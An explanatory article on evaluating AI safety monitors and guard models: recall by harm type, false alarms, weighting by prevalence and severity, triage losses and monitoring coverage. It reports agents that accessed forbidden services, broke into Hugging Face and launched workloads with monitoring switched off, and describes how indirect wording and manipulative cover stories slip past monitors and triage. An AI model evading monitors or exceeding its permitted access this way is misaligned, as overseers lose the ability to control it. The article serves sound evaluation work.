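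Real monitors show the same conflict. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, caught 60.3% of the unsafe texts, and Google's ShieldGemma caught 45.5%. On suicide and self-harm, however, EthicalEye caught 41.6% and ShieldGemma 96.0%. Only 173 texts are of that type, so they hardly affect the overall rate. EthicalEye leads overall because it does better on types such as harassment, the largest in the collection, where it caught 89.5%. A helpline that chose between the two by overall recall would pick EthicalEye, which missed 58.4% of the suicide and self-harm texts.

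Statisticians call the pooled rate micro-averaged recall and the plain mean across types macro-averaged recall. The two are equal when every type has the same number of cases.

### Recall by harm type in BELLS-O

*BELLS-O* tests every harm type with the same number of harmful inputs, so its overall rates are also plain means. The best of them are high. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of harmful inputs, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and Ministral 3B 92.9%, with no significant difference between the first and the other two. The results by type are much less even:

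| Harm type | Mean of 24 monitors | Standard deviation across monitors (points) | Qwen3Guard 8B | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 65.7% | 22.5 | 88.0% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| Hate speech | 73.3% | 18.7 | 85.0% | 64.4% | 76.0% |
| Harmful manipulation | 74.4% | 25.5 | 93.0% | 94.8% | 38.0% |
| Privacy | 76.1% | 26.4 | 93.0% | 93.2% | 46.2% |
| Self-harm | 77.6% | 17.2 | 91.0% | 66.6% | 87.4% |
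| Cyber offences | 85.9% | 26.8 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 20.5 | 100.0% | 93.0% | 68.0% |
| Illegal activities | 86.9% | 18.9 | 98.0% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Physical harm | 90.1% | 12.6 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 90.5% | 14.1 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| Harm to minors | 90.6% | 19.2 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| All types | 81.6% | | 94.9% | 89.5% | 74.1% |

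The monitors caught 77.6% of self-harm prompts on average, compared with 90.1% of physical-harm prompts. A few very weak monitors lower both averages, but they don't explain the gap, because the medians (about 84% and 96%) differ by a similar amount. Recall also varies more between monitors on self-harm than on physical harm, ranging from 36.0% for ShieldGemma to 96.2% for Ministral 3B. The widest spread is in cyber offences, where most monitors caught over 90% of the prompts, while ShieldGemma caught none and a service listed as analyze-text caught 7%. In *BELLS-O*'s single run of analyze-text, the service caught 90% of the self-harm prompts, so it would look excellent in a test limited to the harms it handles well.

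GPT-5.2's overall recall is 15 points higher than that of OpenAI's moderation service, but its recall on self-harm is 21 points lower. The 95% intervals for self-harm don't overlap (57–75% for GPT-5.2 and 79–92% for the moderation service). On harmful manipulation, which includes scams and phishing, GPT-5.2 misses 5% of cases and the moderation service misses 62%. A fraud team would therefore have good reason to choose GPT-5.2, and a crisis team would have good reason to choose the moderation service.

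*BELLS-O* defines a blind spot as a harm type on which a monitor's recall is at least 20 points below its overall rate, and lists 30 of them across inputs and outputs. Some of those close to the 20-point threshold may be due to chance, because the margin of error for a single type can reach about nine points.

A monitor can also miss a harm type in requests but catch it in answers. GPT-5.2's recall on self-harm rises from 66.6% on requests to 95.2% on harmful answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rises from 38.2% to 89.0%. Perhaps a desperate question is easier to mistake for a plea for help than a list of lethal doses is, although *BELLS-O* doesn't test this. The monitor's instruction also affects its performance. Every general-purpose model got the same short instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or not, and in a separate trial a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from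 74.5% to 84.5%. The per-type figures for these models therefore reflect both the model and its instruction.

### Recall bought with false alarms

In *BELLS-O*, Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate on disguised harmful requests, known as jailbreaks, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the disguised harmless requests. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 15.9%. Ranking by recall alone puts Lakera Guard first, even though Youden's *J*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, is 0.13 for Lakera Guard and 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

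A monitor's detection rate on jailbreaks is also an average, taken over attack techniques instead of harm types. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the requests written in encodings such as Base64 but 12% of those drawn as ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form the shapes of letters. Of 19 monitors, 17 caught less than half of the ASCII-art requests. The other two, LLM Guard and PIGuard, were detecting the ASCII art rather than the harm, since LLM Guard flagged every ASCII-art prompt, harmful or harmless, and PIGuard flagged 90% of the harmful ones and 88% of the harmless ones.

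Recall alone is a poor basis for ranking monitors, because a program that flagged every text would have a recall of 100%. Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 guard models by recall, which they call "the critical metric" for safety because missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard ranks first with 84.0%, but the program that flagged everything would rank above it. On this collection, that program would even come seventh by F1, ahead of eight of the 14 models, because 54.7% of the texts are unsafe.

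The study's recall and precision figures are enough to work out what Qwen Guard's lead costs:

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7% |

Qwen Guard flags nearly half of the safe texts. It trails Nemotron Safety, NVIDIA's guard model, by 0.38 to 0.46 on Youden's *J*. It ranks first only if its "controversial" answers count as unsafe, and falls to tenth if they count as safe.

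The last two rows make a fairer comparison because both models have a false-positive rate of 7%. At that rate, Qwen Guard catches almost twice as much as GPT-OSS Safeguard, OpenAI's guard model, so it appears to be the better detector on these texts. It is also reasonable to argue that misses are worse than false alarms when the harm is severe, since no amount of precision makes up for missing three cases in four. That argument supports accepting more false alarms on severe harms, but they still need to be counted.

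The 46% doesn't predict results on ordinary chat, because all the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text scored for toxicity by software. A text counts as safe if it scores 0.5 or less, so many of the safe texts are presumably unpleasant but not quite toxic enough to score higher. A larger version of the same guard flagged none of the 300 everyday prompts in *BELLS-O*.

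The unsafe labels depend on the same cutoff, since 73% of the unsafe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts. When Harsh and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71.2% to 92.3%, although its answers hadn't changed. The software's score also averages a prompt with its continuation, while the study tests guard models on prompts alone, so some of the "misses" may be mild prompts with toxic continuations.

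### The same monitor on different material

Several guard models appear in both comparisons, and two of them ranked in opposite order. In the study by Harsh and colleagues, GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 24.9% of the unsafe texts and the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma caught 45.5%. In *BELLS-O*, GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 89.0% of the harmful prompts and the same version of ShieldGemma caught 18.3%.

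Differences in the mix of harm types can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because ShieldGemma's recall on self-harm alone was 96.0% in one and 36.0% in the other. The studies also used different texts, instructions and model settings, and neither separates the effects of these differences. How hard a harm type is compared with the others also varies between the studies. Average recall on self-harm was 78% in both, but self-harm was the easiest of eight types in one and the fifth hardest of eleven in the other. A report of recall on self-harm should describe the texts tested, which might be direct requests for methods, diary-like confessions or forum posts.

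Recall can vary with the setting as well as the subject. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models on rules from eight domains and found that most were strong in some domains and weak in others. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of violations in cybersecurity but 3.4% of those based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, caught 90.2% of the GDPR violations but 50.3% of those in code generation. Some of these gaps probably reflect what the developers set out to cover. Llama Guard 4 has 14 built-in hazard categories, and many rules from a data protection law may fit none of them. The low figure is therefore less of a criticism of the model, but a company that relied on it to enforce those rules would still miss almost all violations.

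New versions can lose ground in one domain while gaining in others:

| Recall | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging on social media | 36.3% | 54.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.2% | 75.9% |
| GDPR | 60.2% | 3.4% |

On 23 risk categories from Instagram's rules, the average F1 score rose from 0.294 for the first version of Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth. But the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions. An operator who upgraded because of the average would not know about this drop. F1 scores vary as much between categories within one domain as they do between domains. Averaged over all 19 models, F1 on the Instagram rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which includes the fake profiles used in many frauds.

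### The plain mean and the worst type

The simplest and most informative report lists the recall for every type, with its interval and the number of cases. Readers can then apply whatever weights suit them. This is manageable for 11 types, but nobody can compare ten monitors on 400 risk categories by eye. More intervals also make it more likely that at least one is wrong. If each of 11 independent intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true recall, the chance that at least one doesn't is 43%. The operator also eventually has to choose one monitor, which means deciding how much each type counts.

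The plain mean keeps common types from outweighing rare ones, so in the opening example it favours B whatever the mix of traffic. But it can still hide a total failure on one type. A monitor that caught everything in ten types and nothing in the eleventh would have a mean of 91%, slightly above GPT-5.2's in *BELLS-O*. The mean also gives plagiarism the same weight as nerve agents.

Evaluators can keep an overall rate from hiding a failure on one harm type by reporting each monitor's lowest recall on any type. Qwen3Guard 8B still ranks first in *BELLS-O* by this measure, with 85.0% on hate speech. But gpt-oss-120b drops from second to ninth because it caught only 74.6% of the hate speech prompts. The seven monitors between them have lowest recalls from 79.8% to 82.0%, which are far too close to rank with 100 prompts per type.

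The lowest measured recall is also biased downward, while the mean is not. Suppose a monitor's true recall is 90% on all 11 harm types, and the evaluator tests 100 cases of each. By chance, some types will come out at 92% or 93% and others at 86% or 87%. The lowest of the 11 will average about 85%, five points below the true minimum. With 400 types and 100 cases each, it will average about 80%. Testing more harm types, or fewer cases per type, therefore makes an equally good monitor look worse on this measure.

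Evaluators can correct for this bias by splitting the cases in two, using the first half to find the weakest type and the second half to measure its recall. The second measurement avoids the bias because chance in the first half doesn't affect it, but it uses only half the cases. Evaluators can also retest the weakest type on new cases.

The lowest recall also doesn't reflect how serious the weakest harm type is. *BELLS-O* reports that WildGuard's lowest recall is 82.0%, on self-harm, while another guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen, has its lowest, 81.4%, on the type that covers cheating and spam. The two scores are almost equal, but most operators would worry more about the one for self-harm.

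### Weighting by how often each harm occurs

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and make the case for weighting results by real prevalence. They are concerned with tests of models, which measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and they propose this conversion:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

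For a monitor, recall takes the place of the refusal rate, and the result is the share of all traffic that consists of missed cases. Yu and colleagues apply the formula to published refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using the prevalence of each type in WildChat. (The figures below come from the paper's appendix. Its main text swaps the results for violence and sexual content.)

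| Harm type | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates span 17 points, while the expected failures differ by a factor of about a thousand. This difference is the reason to use the method, since an unweighted test doesn't estimate how many failures users will encounter. The numbers are rough because WildChat isn't a representative sample of chatbot use, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and because the multiplication assumes that the sexual content people request there resembles the test prompts.

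They suggest either reporting the calibrated figures beside the raw ones or drawing test prompts in proportion to prevalence. The second option would be a poor way to test a multi-purpose monitor, because a test of 1,000 cases with the WildChat proportions would have about 858 involving sexual content and seven involving self-harm. It's better to test similar numbers of each type and apply the live weights afterwards, using the formula for *R*. The reweighted recall is less precise than you would expect from the size of the test. If fraud makes up 99% of live cases and the test has 100 cases of each type, the reweighted recall depends almost entirely on the 100 fraud cases.

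An exposure-weighted score can also reflect a product's popularity more than its quality. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of their responses to scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator deciding where to look first might want that estimate, but it would mislead a buyer comparing the two models.

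The main objection to weighting by prevalence is that it gives very little weight to rare but catastrophic harms. In the WildChat table, raising the refusal rate for sexual content by one percentage point would prevent 593 failures per million queries, while perfect refusal of self-harm requests would prevent 11. A developer who followed those numbers would put self-harm last. Biological weapons would rank even lower, because their estimated prevalence in an ordinary sample of traffic may well be zero, in which case even a recall of 0% adds no failures to the total. Prevalence can also change, because people who find out that a monitor misses a certain kind of request can send more of them. Weights based on last month's traffic may therefore be least accurate for the harm types with the lowest recall.

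### Adding severity

Yu and colleagues accept that a frequent mild harm may matter less than a rare catastrophic one, and they add a third factor:

risk = failure rate × prevalence × severity.

They illustrate this with copyright claims against a medium-sized platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo. They combine a failure rate of 0.6%, a rough prevalence of 1%, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, about 3.6 million queries a year and typical damages of $31,591. The expected damages are on the order of $10,000 a year. Most of these inputs are stand-ins. The 1%, for instance, is the share of jailbreak attempts of every kind in WildChat, because nobody knows how many of them concern copyright. Even with 202 court awards to draw on, the plausible range of damages is $345 to $2.9 million.

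The same idea gives a severity-weighted recall. If *s*ᵢ is the harm done by one missed case of type *i*, then

*R*ₛ = (*s*₁*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *s*ₖ*w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*s*₁*w*₁ + … + *s*ₖ*w*ₖ).

With 99 fraud cases to each biological one, the ranking of monitors A and B depends on how much worse it is to miss a biological case than a fraud case. If it's 10 times as bad, A scores 90.0% and B 80.9%. If it's 100 times as bad, A scores 67.4% and B 85.0%. The order changes at a ratio of about 30, because A catches 1,485 more fraud cases and B catches 50 more biological ones (1,485 / 50 ≈ 30). Publishing this break-even ratio is more useful than publishing either score, because most readers would find it easy to judge whether a missed biological case is more or less than 30 times as bad, but few could defend an exact severity.

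Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Grades from 1 to 5 rank harms but don't measure how much worse a 5 is than a 4, so using them as weights means assuming the size of each difference. For their mental-health benchmark, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert a clinical scale of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A 3 therefore counts ten times as much as a 1, rather than three times as much. Experts can make such judgements about problems they treat every week, but credible estimates of the severity of a biological attack could differ by several orders of magnitude. The weighted score would then depend mostly on whose estimate the evaluator used.

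Evaluators can avoid having to assign a number to how bad a catastrophe would be by setting a minimum recall for each severe harm type before testing, and using an average only to choose among the monitors that pass. If the minimum for biological misuse is 80%, monitor A fails regardless of how much fraud it catches. The minimum should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval, which makes it harder to meet when there are few test cases. To show that its recall is above 80%, a monitor has to catch at least 88 of 100 biological cases, or all of them if there are only 20.

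## Measuring what the whole chain of safeguards catches

A monitor's recall counts every harmful case it flags, including those that another safeguard would have stopped anyway. A flag prevents no harm if the watched model refuses the request, or if a later filter discards the flag. A monitor's value is the harm it stops that nothing else would have stopped, so an evaluator has to test it together with the safeguards before and after it.

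### Multiplying the stages

In a typical layered monitor, a case leads to a response only if the monitor reads it and flags it, automated triage keeps the flag, and a reviewer escalates it. The share of cases that get through all of this is the end-to-end recall:

end-to-end recall = *c* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃.

Here *c* is coverage, the share of cases that occur where the monitor is running. The monitor flags a share *r*₁ of those cases, triage keeps a share *r*₂ of the flagged ones, and reviewers escalate a share *r*₃ of the ones they receive. If the four values are 90%, 95%, 80% and 90%, end-to-end recall is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.616, or about 62%. For 1,000 cases, the losses look like this:

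| Stage | Share that gets through | Cases lost | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the case | 90% | 100 | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 45 | 855 |
| Triage keeps the flag | 80% | 171 | 684 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 68 | 616 |

The developer could truthfully report that the monitor flags 95% of the cases it reads, although 384 of the 1,000 cases lead to no response. A monitor that flagged every case it read would raise end-to-end recall only to 65%, while improving triage from 80% to 90% would raise it to 69%.

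The multiplication is correct only if each rate is measured on the cases that the earlier stages passed on. Suppose half of the cases are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags all of the blatant cases and 60% of the subtle ones, and reviewers would recognise the same shares if they saw every case. Tested separately, each has a recall of 80%, and multiplying the two gives 64%. But the reviewers see only the cases the monitor flagged, so the two stages together catch all of the blatant cases and 36% of the subtle ones, which is 68% overall. If the reviewers instead recognised 60% of the blatant cases and all of the subtle ones, their separate recall would still be 80%, but the two stages together would catch 60%.

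The errors can be much larger when different teams test the stages on different material, such as when the reviewers' test contains only clear-cut cases. It's safer to run one set of test cases through the whole chain and record where each one drops out. Evaluators of a multi-purpose monitor need this record for every harm type. A triage step that keeps nearly all fraud flags may discard many flags for biological harm because the flagged content resembles ordinary science.

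### Recall on the requests the model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measures how much of a monitor's recall comes from requests the watched model would have refused. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording with the same aim. Two model judges checked that the aim had stayed the same. Two people reviewed 100 of these sets, and one agreed for 97% of them and the other for 100%.

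The watched model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. The study sampled eight replies to each request and counted the request as answered if at least one gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Each monitor's threshold was the score at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The table shows recall on the indirect requests, with separate figures for those Gemma refused and those it answered. The last column shows how many of 344 requests the monitor did not flag in a wording that Gemma answered. Gemma always refused these 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in a softer one.

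| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, and Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. These two monitors and the linear probe all read Gemma's internal activity, and all three missed most of the requests that Gemma answered. Much of this weakness does not show in AUROC. The attention probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on the indirect requests but caught only 22% of the ones Gemma answered.

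A guard with high recall can still add little protection. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests, and the guard caught six of those 12. When the requests were worded indirectly, Gemma answered 340 and the guard caught about 14 of them.

The study graded the answers to the softly worded requests against the original requests, to check whether the softer wording had made the requests mild enough that the model was right to answer them. Two automated graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, and human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

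The refused and answered columns in the table also contain different requests, so the gap between them might reflect severity instead of wording. The study partly rules this out by splitting the results into eight harm categories. In every category, the four text guards' pooled recall was 1.1 to 1.9 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Severity can still vary within a category, so comparing each request with its own rewordings gives stronger evidence. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the same 647 requests when they were worded bluntly and 15% when they were worded indirectly.

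The likely reason is that the watched model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Shifting Qwen3Guard's internal activations in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text, made it flag all of the answered indirect requests in the test, up from 26%. A shift of the same kind, learned only from harmless requests, raised the figure to 96%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The experiment covers only one guard, but the result would be hard to explain if that guard judged only what the user wanted.

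Lower thresholds catch more requests, but more than a third of the 344 still passed on average when the text guards were set to flag up to 10% of harmless chats. The counts also depend on the harmless chats used to set the threshold. WildGuard passed 177 requests with a threshold based on WildChat and 258 with one based on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chats.

The evidence comes from two watched models of similar size. The second, Qwen3-32B, answered even more of the indirect requests (482). It refused 470 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in a softer one, and the best text guard let 195 of these through. The gap between refused and answered requests was smaller than for the first model, and for GPT-OSS Safeguard it almost disappeared in the indirect wording. A model with stronger refusal training might give different results. All the requests were single messages in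 English, and none of the monitors read the models' answers, where the harm may be easier to recognise.

Catching a request that the model would refuse can help investigators find abusive accounts, so the study's claim that this "adds nothing" is right only for a monitor that does no more than block replies. If someone makes ten blunt requests that are all refused, flags on those requests could lead investigators to the account before the person tries a softly worded eleventh that might succeed. An evaluator should therefore report both recall on answered requests, to assess blocking, and recall by account with refused attempts included, to assess enforcement.

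### Why a second monitor may add little

Developers often run two monitors so that one can catch what the other misses. If their miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the chance that both miss a case is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, only the product remains. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases would then miss 1% together, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 5.5%.

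WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 harmful requests, and GPT-OSS Safeguard missed 153. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 79 of the same requests. They both missed 108, which implies a correlation of about 0.34 between their misses. Together they missed far fewer requests than GPT-OSS Safeguard did alone, but they also flagged 1.8% of harmless chats instead of 1%. At that higher false-positive rate, GPT-OSS Safeguard alone missed 116 requests, 8 more than the pair.

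When the study held each pair to a total of 1% false positives, both monitors needed stricter thresholds. The best pair then let through 163 requests, slightly more than the best single monitor. All seven monitors together, also held to 1%, let through 184. When the study averaged the two monitors' scores instead of flagging a request if either monitor did, only one of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor. That pair let through 133 requests.

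The study attributes this mainly to monitors missing the same kind of request, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent. But its figures suggest that the shared false-positive budget matters more. With a total budget of 1%, the best pair would have let through 149 requests even if their misses had been independent, only four fewer than GPT-OSS Safeguard let through alone. However, this calculation takes each monitor's weakness on softly worded requests as given, and the monitors share that weakness.

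Evaluators can run all the monitors on the same cases and count the cases that every monitor misses. They should then compare the combined monitors with the best single monitor at the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, the combination may look better only because it flags more.

### Retraining, and what it cost

The study also trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. The study reset each version's threshold to give 1% false positives on WildChat. The last two columns show false positives on harmless requests worded indirectly and on harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous.

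| Training material | Recall on 105 answered requests | Mean recall on 24 outside benchmarks | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 44% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 46% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 64% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 55% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
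| The same, with two additions to reduce false alarms | 88% | 52% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The third version's training data had indirect wording only in harmful requests, so it learned to treat the wording itself as suspicious. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings fixed most of this. The last version was also trained on harmless requests that contain alarming words, with a penalty for changing the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. These additions halved the false alarms on XSTest, but recall on requests that use persuasion techniques fell from 36% to 23%.

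The study also tried a more obvious remedy for false alarms. It added 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, from a benchmark called OR-Bench, to the training data of the version trained on the original wording. That version's recall on the answered requests then fell from 42% to 4%. Many of the added prompts were indirect and close to a harmful subject, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

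The outside benchmarks measure the benefit better than the 105 test requests do, because the same language model reworded both the training and test requests. The version trained on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings gained 65 points on the test requests and 11 on the outside benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern, but with more false positives. Its recall on the answered requests rose from 5% to 90%, while its false-positive rate on XSTest reached 30%, or 13% with the two additions.

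### When triage discards true cases

Automated triage reduces how many flags people have to read, but it can also discard important ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. The study concerns ordinary security alerts, but its setup resembles a layered monitor. Detectors raise alerts, a language model closes those it classifies as harmless, and people read the rest.

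A two-day run included 73 attacks, and the detectors raised alerts on 39 of them, for a recall of 0.53. Five forms of triage gave these results:

| Triage | Detected attacks lost, of 39 | Recall | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.53 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 17 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, allowed to close fewer alerts | 11 | 0.38 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
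| Gemini 4, with rare and severe alerts sent straight to people | 9 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 agent with tools for investigating | 9 | 0.41 | 9.3 |

Triage kept between 56% and 77% of the attacks that the detectors had found, which is *r*₂ in the formula for end-to-end recall. The remaining alerts had higher precision in every row, so a team that tracked only precision would think triage had succeeded. Canale counts lost attacks as well as closed alerts, and the two counts can differ. Flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but some of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open, so they were not lost.

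A team could also reduce false alarms by raising the detectors' threshold, but the table doesn't include that comparison. A triage model is worth using only if it loses fewer true cases than a higher threshold would at the same number of false alarms. In the study's standard runs, the same detection method had a recall of 0.62 with 30 false alarms a day, and 0.49 when limited to ten. Those runs contained fewer unusual but legitimate events, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the table.

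Triage can also be manipulated because attackers write some of the text the model reads. Within eight attempts, an automated attacker that could retry with new cover stories got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks that flash-lite had not already closed. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, at 17% within four attempts. A triage step tested only on fixed cases may therefore have lower recall against people who adapt than it did in testing.

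Canale recommends deciding in advance which alerts the model may close. In the complete version of this design, high-risk alerts go straight to people, and the model can close others only when it is very confident. This version also used better detectors than those in the table, and they found 127 of 209 attacks over three simulated runs. Of the attacks found, 102 went to people regardless of the model's decision, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, the model dismissed four attacks, and overall recall was 0.57.

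A better triage step can't recover attacks that the detectors miss. The complete design caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The simulation also assumes that every system keeps complete logs, and on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory the detectors found almost nothing within their alert limit. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to an AI company's monitor. The drop in recall from 0.53 to between 0.30 and 0.41 still shows that a later stage can lose more than most detector improvements would add.

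People can drop true cases too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant those observations were. The agents broke into Hugging Face later that month.

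### Coverage as a measured quantity

The Hugging Face incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour. At the time, the company was monitoring many of its largest training runs and a "significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity before the break-in. Even if that's right, it only describes recall on activity that the monitors read. OpenAI's monitors covered none of these evaluations in July, so end-to-end recall on them was zero.

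The share of traffic a company monitors can be very different from the share of serious incidents it monitors. Suppose a company monitors all of its 950,000 coding-agent runs in a month and none of its 50,000 security evaluations. It covers 95% of its traffic, but if 40 of every 100 serious incidents start in the evaluations, it covers only 60% of the incidents. With the other rates from the 62% example, end-to-end recall would be 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 41%.

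In a rare outside attempt to measure coverage at an AI company, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. For agents running on models that match or exceed GPT-5.5, they estimated that 75% to 94% of internal traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents.

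Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic eligible for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July because the monitor skipped the points where an agent condenses its earlier context. If the same gap had affected all eligible traffic, coverage would have been between 68% and 85%. The monitor also started its review only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay review indefinitely.

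These findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI has expanded it since. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. OpenAI first told the researchers that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. Diario TI reports that, according to a later correction, one fix was still in progress. METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

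OpenAI now says that its monitors cover everything its own staff do with Codex. For any model that equals or surpasses GPT-6 Astra, it says they also cover all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and settings where the model can use tools. An evaluator still has to check these claims about intended coverage against records of what the monitor read. The list of all agent runs should come from a separate source, such as computing or billing records. If it came from the monitor's own logs, it would omit runs that never reached the monitor, and coverage would always look complete.

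The behaviour that a monitor is supposed to detect can also cause gaps in its coverage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which an OpenAI agent, while still monitored itself, started a new workload with monitoring turned off. A few such workloads would barely show up in a count of ordinary traffic, although they may be more likely than average to contain a true case. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case (a documented argument that monitoring is adequate) for each category of workload, and to shut down any workload that falls short.

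### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, looked at what AI companies publish about monitoring their internal agents and concluded that outsiders can't judge how well the monitoring works. It knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything on the subject. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take.

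Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many get through the later filters to a human reviewer. In the 62% example, this would mean publishing the 95% but not the 80%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had independently flagged, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases.

GovAI recommends that companies do the following:

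1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that they stand for.

Readers can estimate end-to-end recall from the first three figures. In the same example, a company would report 90% coverage, 76% of attacks sent to review (0.95 × 0.80) and 90% of those escalated. Multiplying these gives 62%. The second and third figures can safely be multiplied if they come from the same transcripts. Multiplying by coverage is less reliable, because the company measures coverage on outputs, while the formula uses coverage of cases. Reporting coverage by type of deployment helps, because readers can then see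 whether the unmonitored part is routine office work or security testing.

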